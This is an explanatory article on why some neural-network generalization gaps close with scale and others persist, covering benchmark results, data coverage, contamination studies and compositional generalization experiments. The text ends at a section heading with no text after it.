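# Why some generalization gaps in neural networks close with scale and others persist

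## What is a generalization gap, and why might scale close it?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers using examples until the network's outputs are mostly right. The network usually does better on inputs that resemble its training examples than on ones that differ from them or combine familiar parts in new ways. Researchers call this shortfall a generalization gap. Some gaps have closed as developers built larger models and trained them on more data, but others have persisted, and researchers do not agree on why.

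One gap closed in 2026, on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions. Players have to work out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning, and their score depends on how many moves they need compared with people. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. The older GPT-5 had a different gap, between recalling facts in the order it read them and recalling them in reverse. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) found that, when answering without written reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored if the question followed the order of the original text, and 74% if the question reversed it.

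The two ARC-AGI-3 figures are not quite comparable, because the models played through different harnesses, the software that shows the game to the model and carries its moves back. Sol's 7.8% comes from the official harness, which discards the model's reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old moves instead of deleting them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the benchmark's organizers at ARC Prize, reports that Astra scored 62.7% in their standard harness and 99.9% in the one with OpenAI's memory features. At Astra's "low" reasoning setting, changing only the harness raised the score from 17.5% to 98%. The fairer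 comparison is therefore 7.8% against 62.7%, which is still a roughly eightfold rise between two successive models.

### Measuring a gap

In-distribution inputs come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution inputs come from a source that differs from it. A generalization gap is the difference between a model's accuracy on inputs like its training data and its accuracy on inputs that differ in a stated way. The words "in a stated way" matter, since one model can have a large gap for longer sentences and none for rarer words. (Statisticians often use the same phrase for the difference between accuracy on the training examples themselves and accuracy on fresh ones from the same source. That is another quantity.)

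Out-of-distribution accuracy can rise with scale while the generalization gap stays the same. Suppose a small model answers 70% of in-distribution questions correctly and 40% of out-of-distribution ones, a gap of 30 percentage points. If a larger model scores 90% and 60%, a plot of out-of-distribution accuracy alone will show a 20-point improvement, but the gap is still 30. The larger model is better at the task in general but no better at handling the change in distribution. If it had scored 90% and 88%, the gap would have shrunk to 2 points, and that reduction would need an explanation.

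An ARC-AGI-3 result includes only the score on unfamiliar games, so measuring the gap would also require a score on familiar ones. The missing score hardly matters when the result is 99.9%, because it couldn't be much higher, but at 62.7% some gap may remain.

"Scale" covers model size (the number of parameters), the amount of training data, and the computing power used for training. The three usually grow together, which makes it hard to tell which of them closed a gap.

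### How a transformer produces an answer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a sequence of layers. Each layer combines information from different tokens and then transforms every list further. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the amount of computation each layer does in parallel. A small research model might have 8 layers and lists of 768 numbers.

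A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, and it produces one output token. The model appends that token to the text and runs again to produce the next. The number of layers limits how many steps can build on each other within one forward pass, however wide the layers are. The model is trained to predict each token from the tokens to its left, so it is never trained to predict earlier text from later text.

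A model can get around the limit on steps by writing a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps that comes before its answer. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of finding two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. The model tries 5 and 5, notes that the product is 25, then tries 3 and 7 and checks both conditions. The model runs another forward pass for each token it writes, and each pass can use the results already written. Without the chain of thought, the model would have to find 3 and 7 within the forward pass that produces the first token of its answer.

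### New combinations of familiar parts

Many of the most studied gaps concern compositional generalization, the handling of new combinations of parts that the model saw separately in training. People do this constantly. For example, anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) tests this ability by having a network translate English sentences into logical forms that record who did what to whom. For "A cat smiled", the right output is cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁), which means that there is a cat, x₁, and a smiling event, x₂, whose agent is that cat. The training set has about 24,000 examples but deliberately leaves out certain combinations, which the generalization test then covers.

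Some of the holes are lexical. In training, the word "hedgehog" appears only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", but in the test it appears as an object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog". Plenty of other nouns appear as objects in training, so only this word's place in the sentence pattern is new. Other holes are structural. Training sentences nest clauses at most two deep, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced". Test sentences nest them three to twelve deep. A sentence three deep is "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced".

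Kim and Linzen trained a transformer and two versions of an older design called the LSTM. The networks got 96–99% of ordinary test sentences right, but 16–35% of the new combinations. The transformer did best, but its gap was still around 60 points, and nearly all of its successes were lexical. Accuracy on nested clauses and phrases was at or near zero, even at depths of three to five, which people can follow. In 90.3% of the errors on nesting, the network stopped its output too early.

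It is unclear how much of this gap reflects a failure to grasp meaning. COGS counts an output as correct only if it matches the expected string exactly, and *ReCOGS* (2023) identified incidental details of the output format that strongly affect the scores. The networks handled the same format on in-distribution examples, so the format alone did not make them fail, but it may well have made the gap look larger than it was.

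### Three explanations

Scale may close a gap by making the test more familiar, because more varied training data increases coverage, the share of a test's cases or combinations that the data contains, exactly or in equivalent form. Some months before Astra appeared, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) wrote in *ARC Prize 2025* that AI reasoning performance "remains fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage". Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) defined coverage exactly in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*. They treat two fragments of input as interchangeable if swapping them never changed the output in the contexts shown in training, and a test input as covered if a chain of such swaps connects it to a training example. Their transformer stayed at chance on uncovered inputs, however long they trained it. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual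 Compositional Generalization?* (2025) attributes generalization to the diversity of combinations in the data and reports that more data of the same kind was not enough.

A rival explanation is that larger models learn general procedures. A general procedure is an internal computation that gives the right answer for a whole class of inputs, seen or unseen, as long addition does for numbers nobody has added before. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, argue that scale favours such procedures because memorizing comes to require so much capacity. If each task combines 3 building blocks, increasing the number of available blocks from 16 to 32 raises the number of combinations from 560 to 4,960. A network that memorizes combinations must keep pace with that growth, whereas Redhardt and colleagues prove that a general solution to their tasks needs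 a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of blocks. In their experiments, plain networks learned to handle new combinations as data and model size increased. However, the training tasks must sufficiently cover the space of possible tasks, and scale cannot make up for a building block that never appears in training.

The remaining explanation for the gaps that persist is design, meaning how developers build or train the network. If the cause lies in the architecture or the training method, scaling up everything else should leave the gap roughly unchanged. Kim and Linzen concluded that higher scores on COGS would require a stronger built-in bias towards structure than transformers and LSTMs have, and *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) argues for the claim in its title. Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization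 in Neural Networks*, gave a computer-checked proof that a model can be guaranteed to generalize in this way only if its chain of computations matches the structure of the task. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes failures on reversed facts to left-to-right prediction. Not everyone accepts that such limits are built in. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, reduced the reversal failure by changing only the training data.

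### Why successive commercial models cannot settle it

All three explanations can account for the jump from Sol to Astra. OpenAI attributes Astra to advances "across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", so both its training on a mass of text and its training on rewarded attempts changed. The architecture may have changed too. Raschka discusses a press report that Astra passes its input through the same layers more than once, which would add depth without adding parameters. OpenAI has not confirmed this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said only that the depth of computation in its current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and Raschka points out that ordinary extra layers would fit that statement equally well. He guesses that Astra does repeat layers but succeeds mostly because of better training recipes and data.

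Some evidence for coverage comes from reports, which Raschka also mentions, that OpenAI bought tens of thousands of Mac computers on which its models practise operating software. Experimenting with an unknown program until it does something useful is somewhat like experimenting with an unknown game. ARC Prize scored Astra on games it has not released, which guards against memorized solutions, but the training data may still contain very similar games. The case for general procedures draws on ARC Prize's observation that Astra turned each new game into a compact set of symbolic rules and planned with them. The repeated layers, if they exist, would support design as an explanation. The weights are not public, so outsiders cannot remove one ingredient and measure how the score changes.

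Fixing the architecture and the training method would still leave size entangled with data. Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, offer a simple model of how the two interact. They picture learning as progress down a list of patterns ranked from common to rare, in which the pattern at rank *k* has a frequency proportional to *k*^−α, with α greater than 1. A model masters the list as far as some frontier, and its remaining avoidable error is the total frequency of everything beyond it. With *D* training examples the frontier lies at a rank proportional to *D*^(1/α), so if α is 2, a hundred times more data moves it ten times further down. Model size and computing power impose frontiers of their own. The error that remains is roughly the largest of the three:

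remaining error ≈ max(error from limited size, error from limited data, error from limited compute)

A developer who enlarges only the model soon reaches the limit set by data, and the extra parameters are then wasted. This is a good reason to enlarge everything at once, but the developer then can't tell from the fall in error which limit had been holding the model back. The formula helps explain this problem, but it can't be used to decide between the explanations, because Zou and colleagues assume that no learner can reliably master a pattern absent from its training data, which people who believe in general procedures deny.

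Researchers who train their own models can change one thing at a time. When Kim and Linzen gave their transformer five times as many parameters and the same training data, average accuracy on the new combinations did not improve and, if anything, fell. When they instead raised the number of training examples for each word like "hedgehog" from one to 100, accuracy rose significantly in all three networks, though this remedy applies only to the lexical cases, not to nesting. Chang and colleagues varied the size of their models from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the amount of training data needed grew with task complexity at the same rate at every size. Both results suggest that the coverage of the training data matters more than model size. But Kim and Linzen's transformer had only about 9.5 million parameters and no training beyond COGS, and Chang and colleagues deliberately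 built tasks in which substituting familiar fragments was the main route to a right answer, so these experiments offered little chance to detect whether a larger model had learned anything more general.

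## How much of the test is already in the training data?

A few words, facts and types of problem appear constantly in text, while a huge number of others appear only occasionally. A small training set contains the common ones but misses most of the rest. A larger set includes more of the rare ones. According to the coverage explanation, a model's score can therefore rise even if the model has become no better at handling anything unfamiliar.

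### How more data reaches rarer patterns

The ranked list of patterns from Zou and colleagues makes this precise. The probability that an example shows the pattern at rank *k* is

p(k) = 1 / (Z · k^α)

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With *D* independent training examples, the chance that pattern *k* appears in none of them is

(1 − p(k))^D ≈ e^(−D · p(k))

This chance is close to 0 for common patterns and close to 1 for very rare ones. The changeover comes where D · p(k) is about 1, which means that the data should contain the pattern about once. Solving for *k* gives the frontier:

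k* ≈ (D / Z)^(1/α)

Adding up the probabilities of everything beyond the frontier gives the uncovered share of the distribution, which shrinks in proportion to D^(−(α−1)/α).

Suppose α is 2, so that frequency is proportional to 1/k² and Z is about 1.64. Ten thousand examples then cover patterns down to about rank 78 and leave roughly 0.8% of the distribution uncovered. A million examples reach about rank 780 and leave 0.08%. A hundred times as much data covers ten times as many patterns and cuts the uncovered share tenfold. More data reduces the uncovered share much less when the tail is heavier. If α is 1.1, the same hundredfold increase covers about 66 times as many patterns but cuts the uncovered share by only a third, because extremely rare patterns make up so much of the distribution.

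A model may need to see a pattern *m* times to learn it, in which case D/m replaces D in the formula. With α at 2 and *m* at 100, a model trained on a million examples learns patterns up to rank 78 instead of 780, though further data still raises that rank by the same proportion as before.

Zou and colleagues confirmed these rates on an artificial task with 1,000 distinct tokens, whose frequencies they set themselves. This shows that the algebra works when its assumptions hold. The main concern is its assumption that the task splits into independent sub-problems, so that learning one pattern doesn't help with the others. This is reasonable for learning capital cities but not for addition, where learning to carry a digit in one sum ought to help with every other sum.

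### Gaps that more data should leave open

More data from the same source can't cover a pattern that the source never produces. The COGS training sentences never nest clauses more than two deep, so a million more sentences of the same kind would still contain no example at depth three. If generalization depends entirely on coverage, that gap closes only when someone changes the source.

Gaps should also persist for a long time when rare things appear more often in a test than in ordinary text. Suppose, in the example with α at 2, that a test covers each of the 10,000 most common patterns equally often. A model that can answer only what its training data covers would get 0.8% right after ten thousand examples and 7.8% after a million. Its in-distribution accuracy would be above 99% in both cases, so the generalization gap would narrow only from about 98 points to 92. Closing it would take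 more than 160 million examples.

New combinations are harder still, because the probabilities of their parts multiply. In the same example, a part at rank 100 appears in about one in 16,000 training examples. If two such parts occur independently, they appear together in about one in 270 million. A training set can therefore contain every part many times and still lack most of the pairs.

### Searching a training corpus for test items

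A training text can reveal how to solve a test question without repeating its wording. Developers routinely remove training documents that share long strings of text with a test, but this doesn't catch paraphrases. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call a training item a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, however different the two look. In one of their examples, a test question asks for a program to flatten a nested list, and the training data contained a program that does this by another method, with different variable names. They call training on such items soft contamination.

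Researchers searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data. They covered a random 1% of the pretraining text and all of the smaller datasets from the later training stages, about 260 gigabytes in total. They used an embedding model to convert each chunk of text and each test item into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content had similar lists. For two programming benchmarks, they drew candidates from the 0.1% of chunks most similar to each test item and had another language model judge which were real duplicates. They inspected the matches for two reasoning benchmarks by hand.

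The results varied enormously. Every problem in MBPP, a set of beginner-level Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the competition problems in CodeForces. For MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries, they found none. ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, had few semantic duplicates, but at least 49.5% of its test puzzles appeared word for word in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. (For the larger puzzles the share was 70% or more. The Olmo team has since fixed the mistake.)

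The CodeForces figure is probably too low, because the search covered only 1% of the pretraining text and the judge missed about 30% of the pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem. Spiesberger and colleagues also ran published decontamination methods on the duplicates they had confirmed, and no single method removed more than 6.5% of them.

### What training on duplicates does

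To measure the effect, the researchers trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark and then tested it on both halves. Some duplicates were exact copies. Others were new versions written by language models, such as a murder story with the same solution but different facts about the innocent suspect. The researchers also tested whether the gains carried over to a related benchmark. For MuSR, they used detective puzzles; for ZebraLogic, school science questions; and for MBPP, another set of Python problems called HumanEval. All scores are percentages.

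| Benchmark | Type of duplicate | Before | Duplicated half | Held-out half | Related benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | exact | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3, 27.7 |
| MuSR | semantic | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3, 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | exact | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1, 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | semantic (paraphrased) | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1, 49.3 |
| MBPP | exact | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3, 49.2 |
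| MBPP | semantic | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |

On MuSR, the held-out half gained as much as the duplicated half, so the model cannot simply have memorized answers. Training on similar material was not enough either, since using the corpus texts that most resembled MuSR stories without duplicating them changed accuracy by less than 3 points. The results on the other two benchmarks are less clear. Many of the "held-out" ZebraLogic puzzles were in the model's earlier training data. On MBPP, the held-out half gained 7 points, but the standard errors are more than 3 points, so the gain could be noise.

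Spiesberger and colleagues call the overall pattern shallow generalization, meaning that a gain spreads within a benchmark but not to related ones. The evidence that gains don't spread to related benchmarks is weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the detective puzzles, where guessing gives about 24%, so a modest improvement in detective work might not have shown up. Science questions have little to do with logic grids. HumanEval is the closest match of the three, and semantic duplicates raised the score on it by almost 12 points.

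It is also unclear what the model learned from the MuSR duplicates. The training answers included step-by-step reasoning from Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, and a better teacher produced larger gains. Olmo 3 may have learned a method for working through murder mysteries of this type. Whether to call that coverage or a narrow general procedure depends on how different two problems can be and still count as equivalent.

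A further experiment used a more realistic rate of duplication. From the MBPP results, the researchers estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They mixed semantic duplicates of MuSR stories into ordinary training data at that rate. In Olmo 3 and two Qwen models, accuracy on held-out stories ended 10 to 11 points higher than after clean training. Part of the difference for Olmo 3 came from the cleanly trained model, whose accuracy fell from 57.4% to 51.0% in the second half of training. The rate was also estimated from MBPP's beginner Python exercises and isn't realistic for MuSR, for which the search had found no duplicates.

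### Exact copies in small models

Adding test items to the training data of a model trained from scratch gives a cleaner measure of contamination's causal effect. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues did this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026) with MATH, a benchmark of competition problems that require the model to write out a solution. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set. They presented an earlier version of the paper at NeurIPS 2025 as *Causally Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Benchmarks*.

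With up to about ten copies of the test problems in the training data, scores stayed near those of uncontaminated models. At around 100 copies, they jumped to near the maximum, which fits the idea that a model needs to see a pattern some minimum number of times. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. But the gains applied only to the exact text that had been copied. When the researchers reworded the problems and kept the numbers, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, no model solved more than 0.04% of them.

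Olmo 3's gains on MuSR, unlike those of Schaeffer and colleagues' models on MATH, extended to examples that were not in its training data. One likely reason is that Schaeffer and colleagues' models could barely solve any MATH problems to begin with, so they had no existing skill for the copies to improve. Olmo 3 has 7 billion parameters and could already solve two-thirds of the mysteries. The models also trained on very different amounts of test data. For the largest of the small models, 100 copies of the MATH test set made up about 2% of the training data.

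When Schaeffer and colleagues kept the number of copies of the test set fixed and added fresh text, heavily contaminated models got worse at predicting the test solutions. This does not fit the simple formula, in which extra data never does harm. The proportion of relevant data therefore matters, as well as the number of times a pattern appears.

They also found that sensitivity to temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, is a useful sign of memorization. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on ten copies or fewer, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. A model reproducing a memorized solution cannot recover once it picks a wrong token, and longer solutions give it more chances to pick one.

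### Common numbers and rare numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues had already found evidence that frequency matters. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), they counted how often each number appeared in the training data of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and compared the counts with the model's accuracy at arithmetic. When the prompt included two worked examples, GPT-J was 77.6 percentage points more accurate at multiplying the most common tenth of the numbers than the rarest tenth. For addition the difference was 16.8 points. GPT-J's accuracy at multiplying with 23 and with 24 differed by more than 20 points, though someone who knows how to multiply should do about as well with either.

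Even the "rare" numbers in this study appeared millions of times, so GPT-J had certainly seen them, but it may not have seen the particular products. The frequency effect disappeared on one task, converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. GPT-J reached 99.6% accuracy on it with eight worked examples. We would expect a general procedure to work equally well on common and rare inputs, although Razeghi and colleagues caution that they may have counted the wrong thing. They make no causal claim about any of their results. Common numbers tend to be small or round, which would make them easier to multiply regardless of how often they appeared.

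Later work suggests that the effect of frequency depends on the task. In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) studied the Pythia models, which range from 13 million to 12 billion parameters and share a training corpus. They measured the correlation between a model's output probabilities and how often matching phrases appeared together in that corpus. As models grew, the correlation strengthened for trivia questions but weakened for translation and reasoning, even though performance improved on all of them. This is evidence against the view that coverage explains every gain from scale, but it is not decisive. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the grade-school maths problems in the reasoning test, and a weak correlation may only mean that phrase counts are a poor measure of what matters for reasoning.

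Larger models may also need fewer examples of each fact. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that the more often two related terms appeared together, the closer the model's internal representation of their relation was to a simple linear form (a correlation of 0.82). Models with 6 and 7 billion parameters reached that form after far fewer appearances than one with 1 billion. This is only a hint, since the comparison covers just three models. If it holds, larger models have a lower threshold *m*, so the same data covers more for them.

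In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the causal test that Razeghi and colleagues had called for. They trained small models on ordinary text plus some comparison sentences, then asked questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, the models picked the country that appeared more often in the training text, here France. Later they picked whichever came first or last in the question, and finally they learned to choose correctly. When the researchers evened out how often each country appeared, the early bias weakened and the models learned to answer correctly sooner. Without enough comparison sentences, the models never learned the task.

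The bias towards common names shrank during training but never disappeared. Chan and colleagues also examined published OLMo-2 models, which were trained only on natural text. The versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters never learned to compare areas, but those with 13 billion and 32 billion did. So the text contained the necessary information, but the smaller models did not learn to use it.

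### Does coverage explain the gains?

Finding duplicates of test problems in the training data shows that they could explain a high score, but doesn't prove that they do. Olmo 3's training data contained a duplicate of every MBPP problem, yet the model solved only 46.4% of them before the extra training. It solved 66.0% of the MuSR mysteries, where guessing between the two suspects would give 50%, even though the search found no duplicates of them. Some duplicates may exist in pretraining text that the researchers did not search. On CodeForces, easier problems were more likely to have duplicates, so a model would do better on the problems with duplicates even if the duplicates didn't help it.

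Olmo 3's ZebraLogic scores give a rough idea of how much coverage contributed in one case. The model's score rose from 18% to 28.4% during a training stage in whose data Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates of the puzzles. It then rose to 32.9% during a stage whose data contained exact copies of about half of them. They attribute the first increase to better logical reasoning and the second mostly to the copies. If that is right, the copies account for less than a third of the total gain.

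A more direct argument against the coverage explanation is that models now solve problems nobody had solved. In December 2026, Anthropic's model Claude produced a five-page solution to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about linear operators, which are rules for transforming the points of a space. The question is whether every bounded operator on a separable infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. Antipov reported in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026) that the proof passed a machine check.

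No training corpus could have contained a solved duplicate, in Spiesberger and colleagues' sense, of this problem, because learning from it would have been enough to settle the question. This rules out the simplest coverage explanation, that a model succeeds only where its training data contains the answer in some form. But one proof doesn't show how often the model succeeds on problems of similar difficulty.

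The parts of the proof were plausibly in the training data. Per Enflo and Charles Read answered the same question in the 1980s for Banach spaces, a broader class than Hilbert spaces, and training data that covers mathematics widely will include their techniques. But if the data supplied only the parts, coverage still has to explain how the model combined them in a way that nobody had written down, even though the formula implies that a combination that never appears in the data stays unlearned.

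## What happens when data and model size are varied separately?

Researchers who build their own training data know which combinations it contains, and can vary those combinations and the model's size separately. If gaps close only because the data covers more combinations, adding combinations should help a great deal, while enlarging the model should do little for those still missing. If larger models learn more general procedures, they should handle more of the missing combinations after training on the same data. A gap caused by the network's design should remain after either change.

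### More examples or more combinations

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh trained an image classifier to name two attributes of a picture, such as colour and shape. In one experiment each attribute had three values, and training included only three of the nine combinations. The network, a standard design called ResNet-50, stayed the same. Quadrupling the number of images, from 7,500 to 30,000 on two of the datasets, barely helped. Accuracy on the unseen combinations was still 60–80% lower than on the seen ones.

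This result is not surprising, because if every red object in training is a square, the images don't show whether the label "red" refers to the colour or the shape, and adding more red squares doesn't resolve the ambiguity. But even under a milder restriction, where the network was trained on each of three digits in two of the three colours, its accuracy at recognizing the digits fell by about 78% on the remaining combinations.

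More variety worked much better. Accuracy on unseen combinations rose when each attribute had more possible values, even with the number of images fixed, and when each value was paired with more values of the other attributes. Networks that saw less than 10% of the combinations did no better than chance on the rest. Those that saw 25–75% reached 60–80% accuracy, and those that saw more than 75% usually exceeded 90%. Uselis and colleagues used the test images to choose the best version of each network, which biases these figures upward.

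Variety also helps transformers that write programs. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) gave their models 1,000 pairs of numbers, such as (2, 4) and (3, 9), and asked for a formula that produces them, in this case x × x. They generated about 7 million formulas with up to six operations and measured how much the formulas differed in structure (how they are written) and in behaviour (the shape of their graphs). They then drew three training sets of a million formulas each, one spread evenly over structures, one over behaviours, and one over both. The table shows the percentage of new formulas that each model got right in one attempt.

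| Training set spread over | Test spread over structures | Test spread over behaviours | Test spread over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structures | 18.4 | 13.2 | 15.5 |
| Behaviours | 10.6 | 30.5 | 9.9 |
| Both | 19.5 | 18.9 | 19.3 |

The model trained for variety in behaviour lost about two-thirds of its accuracy on the other two tests. Training for variety in both respects removed the gap, but that model scored only 18.9% on the behaviour test, compared with 30.5% for the model trained for variety in behaviour alone.

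### Removing drawings from web-scale data

Two studies of CLIP apply the same method to tens of millions of real images. CLIP learns from captioned pictures on the web and can then choose the right label for a new picture. It recognizes sketches and paintings far better than older models trained on ImageNet, a collection of mostly photographs. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) asked whether this was because CLIP had trained on pictures very similar to the test sketches. From a training set of about 200 million images, they removed every image that resembled a test sketch more closely than anything in ImageNet did. Training without these 8.3 million images lowered accuracy on sketches only from 50.2% to 44.8%. They would have expected about 14% from an ImageNet model that was equally accurate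 on photographs.

This was weaker evidence against the coverage explanation than it first appeared, because the researchers had removed only the closest matches and other sketches remained. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, trained a classifier to separate photographs from what they call renditions, such as drawings, paintings and clip art. They found that a version of the 2023 training set pruned for six tests at once still contained at least 11 million renditions.

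They then trained CLIP on 57 million photographs alone. It scored 17.8% on renditions, while the same model trained on a random sample of equal size scored 39.6%. The photograph-only model did slightly better on photographs. Replacing 13 million of its training photographs with renditions raised the rendition score to 40.8%, so the missing renditions were enough to account for the loss. Dataset size made little difference to the relative gap, since from 4 million to 57 million images, CLIP trained only on photographs reached roughly 40% of the rendition accuracy of CLIP trained on mixed data.

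The two results are compatible. In the 2023 experiments, CLIP may have learned what sketches look like from the ones that remained, learned what the objects look like from photographs, and combined the two. In the 2024 experiments, the style was missing. Photographs still helped somewhat, since models that started with more of them needed far fewer renditions to reach a given score. Mayilvahanan and colleagues kept model size fixed, so their experiments don't show whether a larger model would have learned more from the photographs.

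### Which combinations the data must contain

Redhardt and colleagues used artificial tasks to study what training data needs to include. They built each task from several blocks, which are grids of numbers, by scaling each block by its own strength and adding them together. The total becomes the weights of a tiny network that turns 16 input numbers into 16 output numbers. The learner receives the inputs and a description of the task and has to reproduce the outputs. It can get unlimited fresh inputs, so the only limit on the data is the number of different tasks.

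In an experiment with 16 blocks, networks failed on new tasks when a block was missing from training. They also failed when every block appeared but the blocks fell into two groups that never mixed. Redhardt and colleagues say the training tasks have connected support when there is no such split. Without connected support, different sets of blocks can fit the training tasks perfectly but give different answers on tasks that mix the groups, so no learner is guaranteed to find the right answer, whatever its size. Scores also fell when some blocks were rare, but not when a few were especially common.

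Colours and shapes show why mixing matters. Suppose a network represents a red square by adding a list of numbers for "red" to a list for "square", and does the same for every other combination. It can then work out an unseen combination from three seen ones:

red square = red circle − blue circle + blue square

If red and blue appear only with circles and squares, while green and yellow appear only with triangles and stars, no such sum gives a red triangle. Uselis and colleagues proved that when representations are additive in this way, as few as two combinations per value can be enough to get all the others right. Their own networks became strongly additive only after seeing more than about three-quarters of the combinations, far more than this minimum.

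Redhardt and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tried to recover a task's blocks from the network's internal activations with a linear decoder, which can only take weighted sums. In one version, the network had to infer the task from example inputs and outputs. A linear decoder applied to those examples did worse than always guessing the average, but one applied to the network's third layer recovered the blocks well (an R² of 0.90, where 1 is perfect). Across networks, the better the decoder worked, the better the network did on new tasks. Some networks that failed had been given an explicit list of the blocks, but the decoder could no longer recover it from their deeper layers.

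Even when the data contains the right combinations, a network may need to see the evidence several times. Chang and colleagues used tasks with three input symbols. A random table turns the first two into a hidden middle symbol, and a second random table turns the middle symbol and the third input into the answer. Every table entry needed for the main test appears in training, but in different combinations. With 50 possible symbols, 5,000 examples are enough to cover all the test inputs. Yet an 8-layer transformer succeeded only once it had about 20,000 examples, roughly a third of all available combinations. At that point it abruptly went from failure to near-perfect accuracy.

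### Enlarging the model on fixed data

Chang and colleagues then measured how the amount of data needed grows with the number of symbols, *n*. It grew in proportion to n^2.26 for two-step tasks and n^2.58 for three-step tasks. Doubling *n* therefore multiplies the data needed by about 4.8 for two steps and 6 for three. The exponents were the same at every model size up to 1.5 billion parameters.

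A rough count shows where the two-step exponent comes from. There are n² possible first pairs, and about *n* of them lead to each middle symbol. A training set of *N* examples shows each pair with about N/n² different third symbols. Two pairs that lead to the same middle symbol therefore have about

(N/n²)² / n = N²/n⁵

third symbols in common. These shared contexts are the only evidence that the two pairs are interchangeable. Suppose the model needs *k* of them before it treats the pairs alike. While N²/n⁵ is small, the chance that two given pairs share that many is roughly (N²/n⁵)^k. Each pair has about *n* possible partners, so it can expect to find one when n · (N²/n⁵)^k reaches 1. Solving for *N* gives

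N ≈ n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

which is the rate that Chang and colleagues proved, leaving aside some slower-growing factors. If *k* is 2, the exponent is 2.25, very close to the measured 2.26. Model size doesn't enter the calculation, because it concerns only the evidence that the data contains.

The exponent describes only how fast the data requirement grows, so a larger model could have the same exponent and still need, say, half as many examples at every point on the curve. But in one variant of the task, extra size made no significant difference to accuracy either. In this variant, the second symbol affects the answer both directly and through the middle symbol, so two pairs are interchangeable only if they share the second symbol as well as the middle one. The 8-layer transformer fell short even with about 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 available combinations, and the model with 1.5 billion parameters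 did little better.

Redhardt and colleagues found that, given enough training tasks, networks did better on new tasks as they grew from around 100,000 to around 10 million parameters. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks, so a smaller share was enough when there were more possible tasks. Transformers needed fewer training tasks than plain networks.

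The results of Voigt and colleagues lie between these two. They trained models of 2 to 8 layers on the most typical 80% of formulas and tested them on the outlying 20%. When "outlying" meant unusual behaviour, the model got 13.1% right on both typical and outlying formulas. When it meant unusual structure, accuracy fell from 18.8% on typical formulas to 13.0% on outlying ones. Larger models did better on both typical and unusual structures, but the gap between the two widened. Even on familiar formulas, each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computing power by a constant factor, so this requirement reflects the difficulty of the task in general and not only of the unfamiliar part.

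Voigt and colleagues also found that when a model was tested on formulas from a different distribution than its training data, the ones it solved were closer to that data than the ones it missed. They interpret this as a kind of approximate retrieval. The finding fits the coverage explanation, although distant formulas may also be harder for other reasons, such as length.

### Why the results differ

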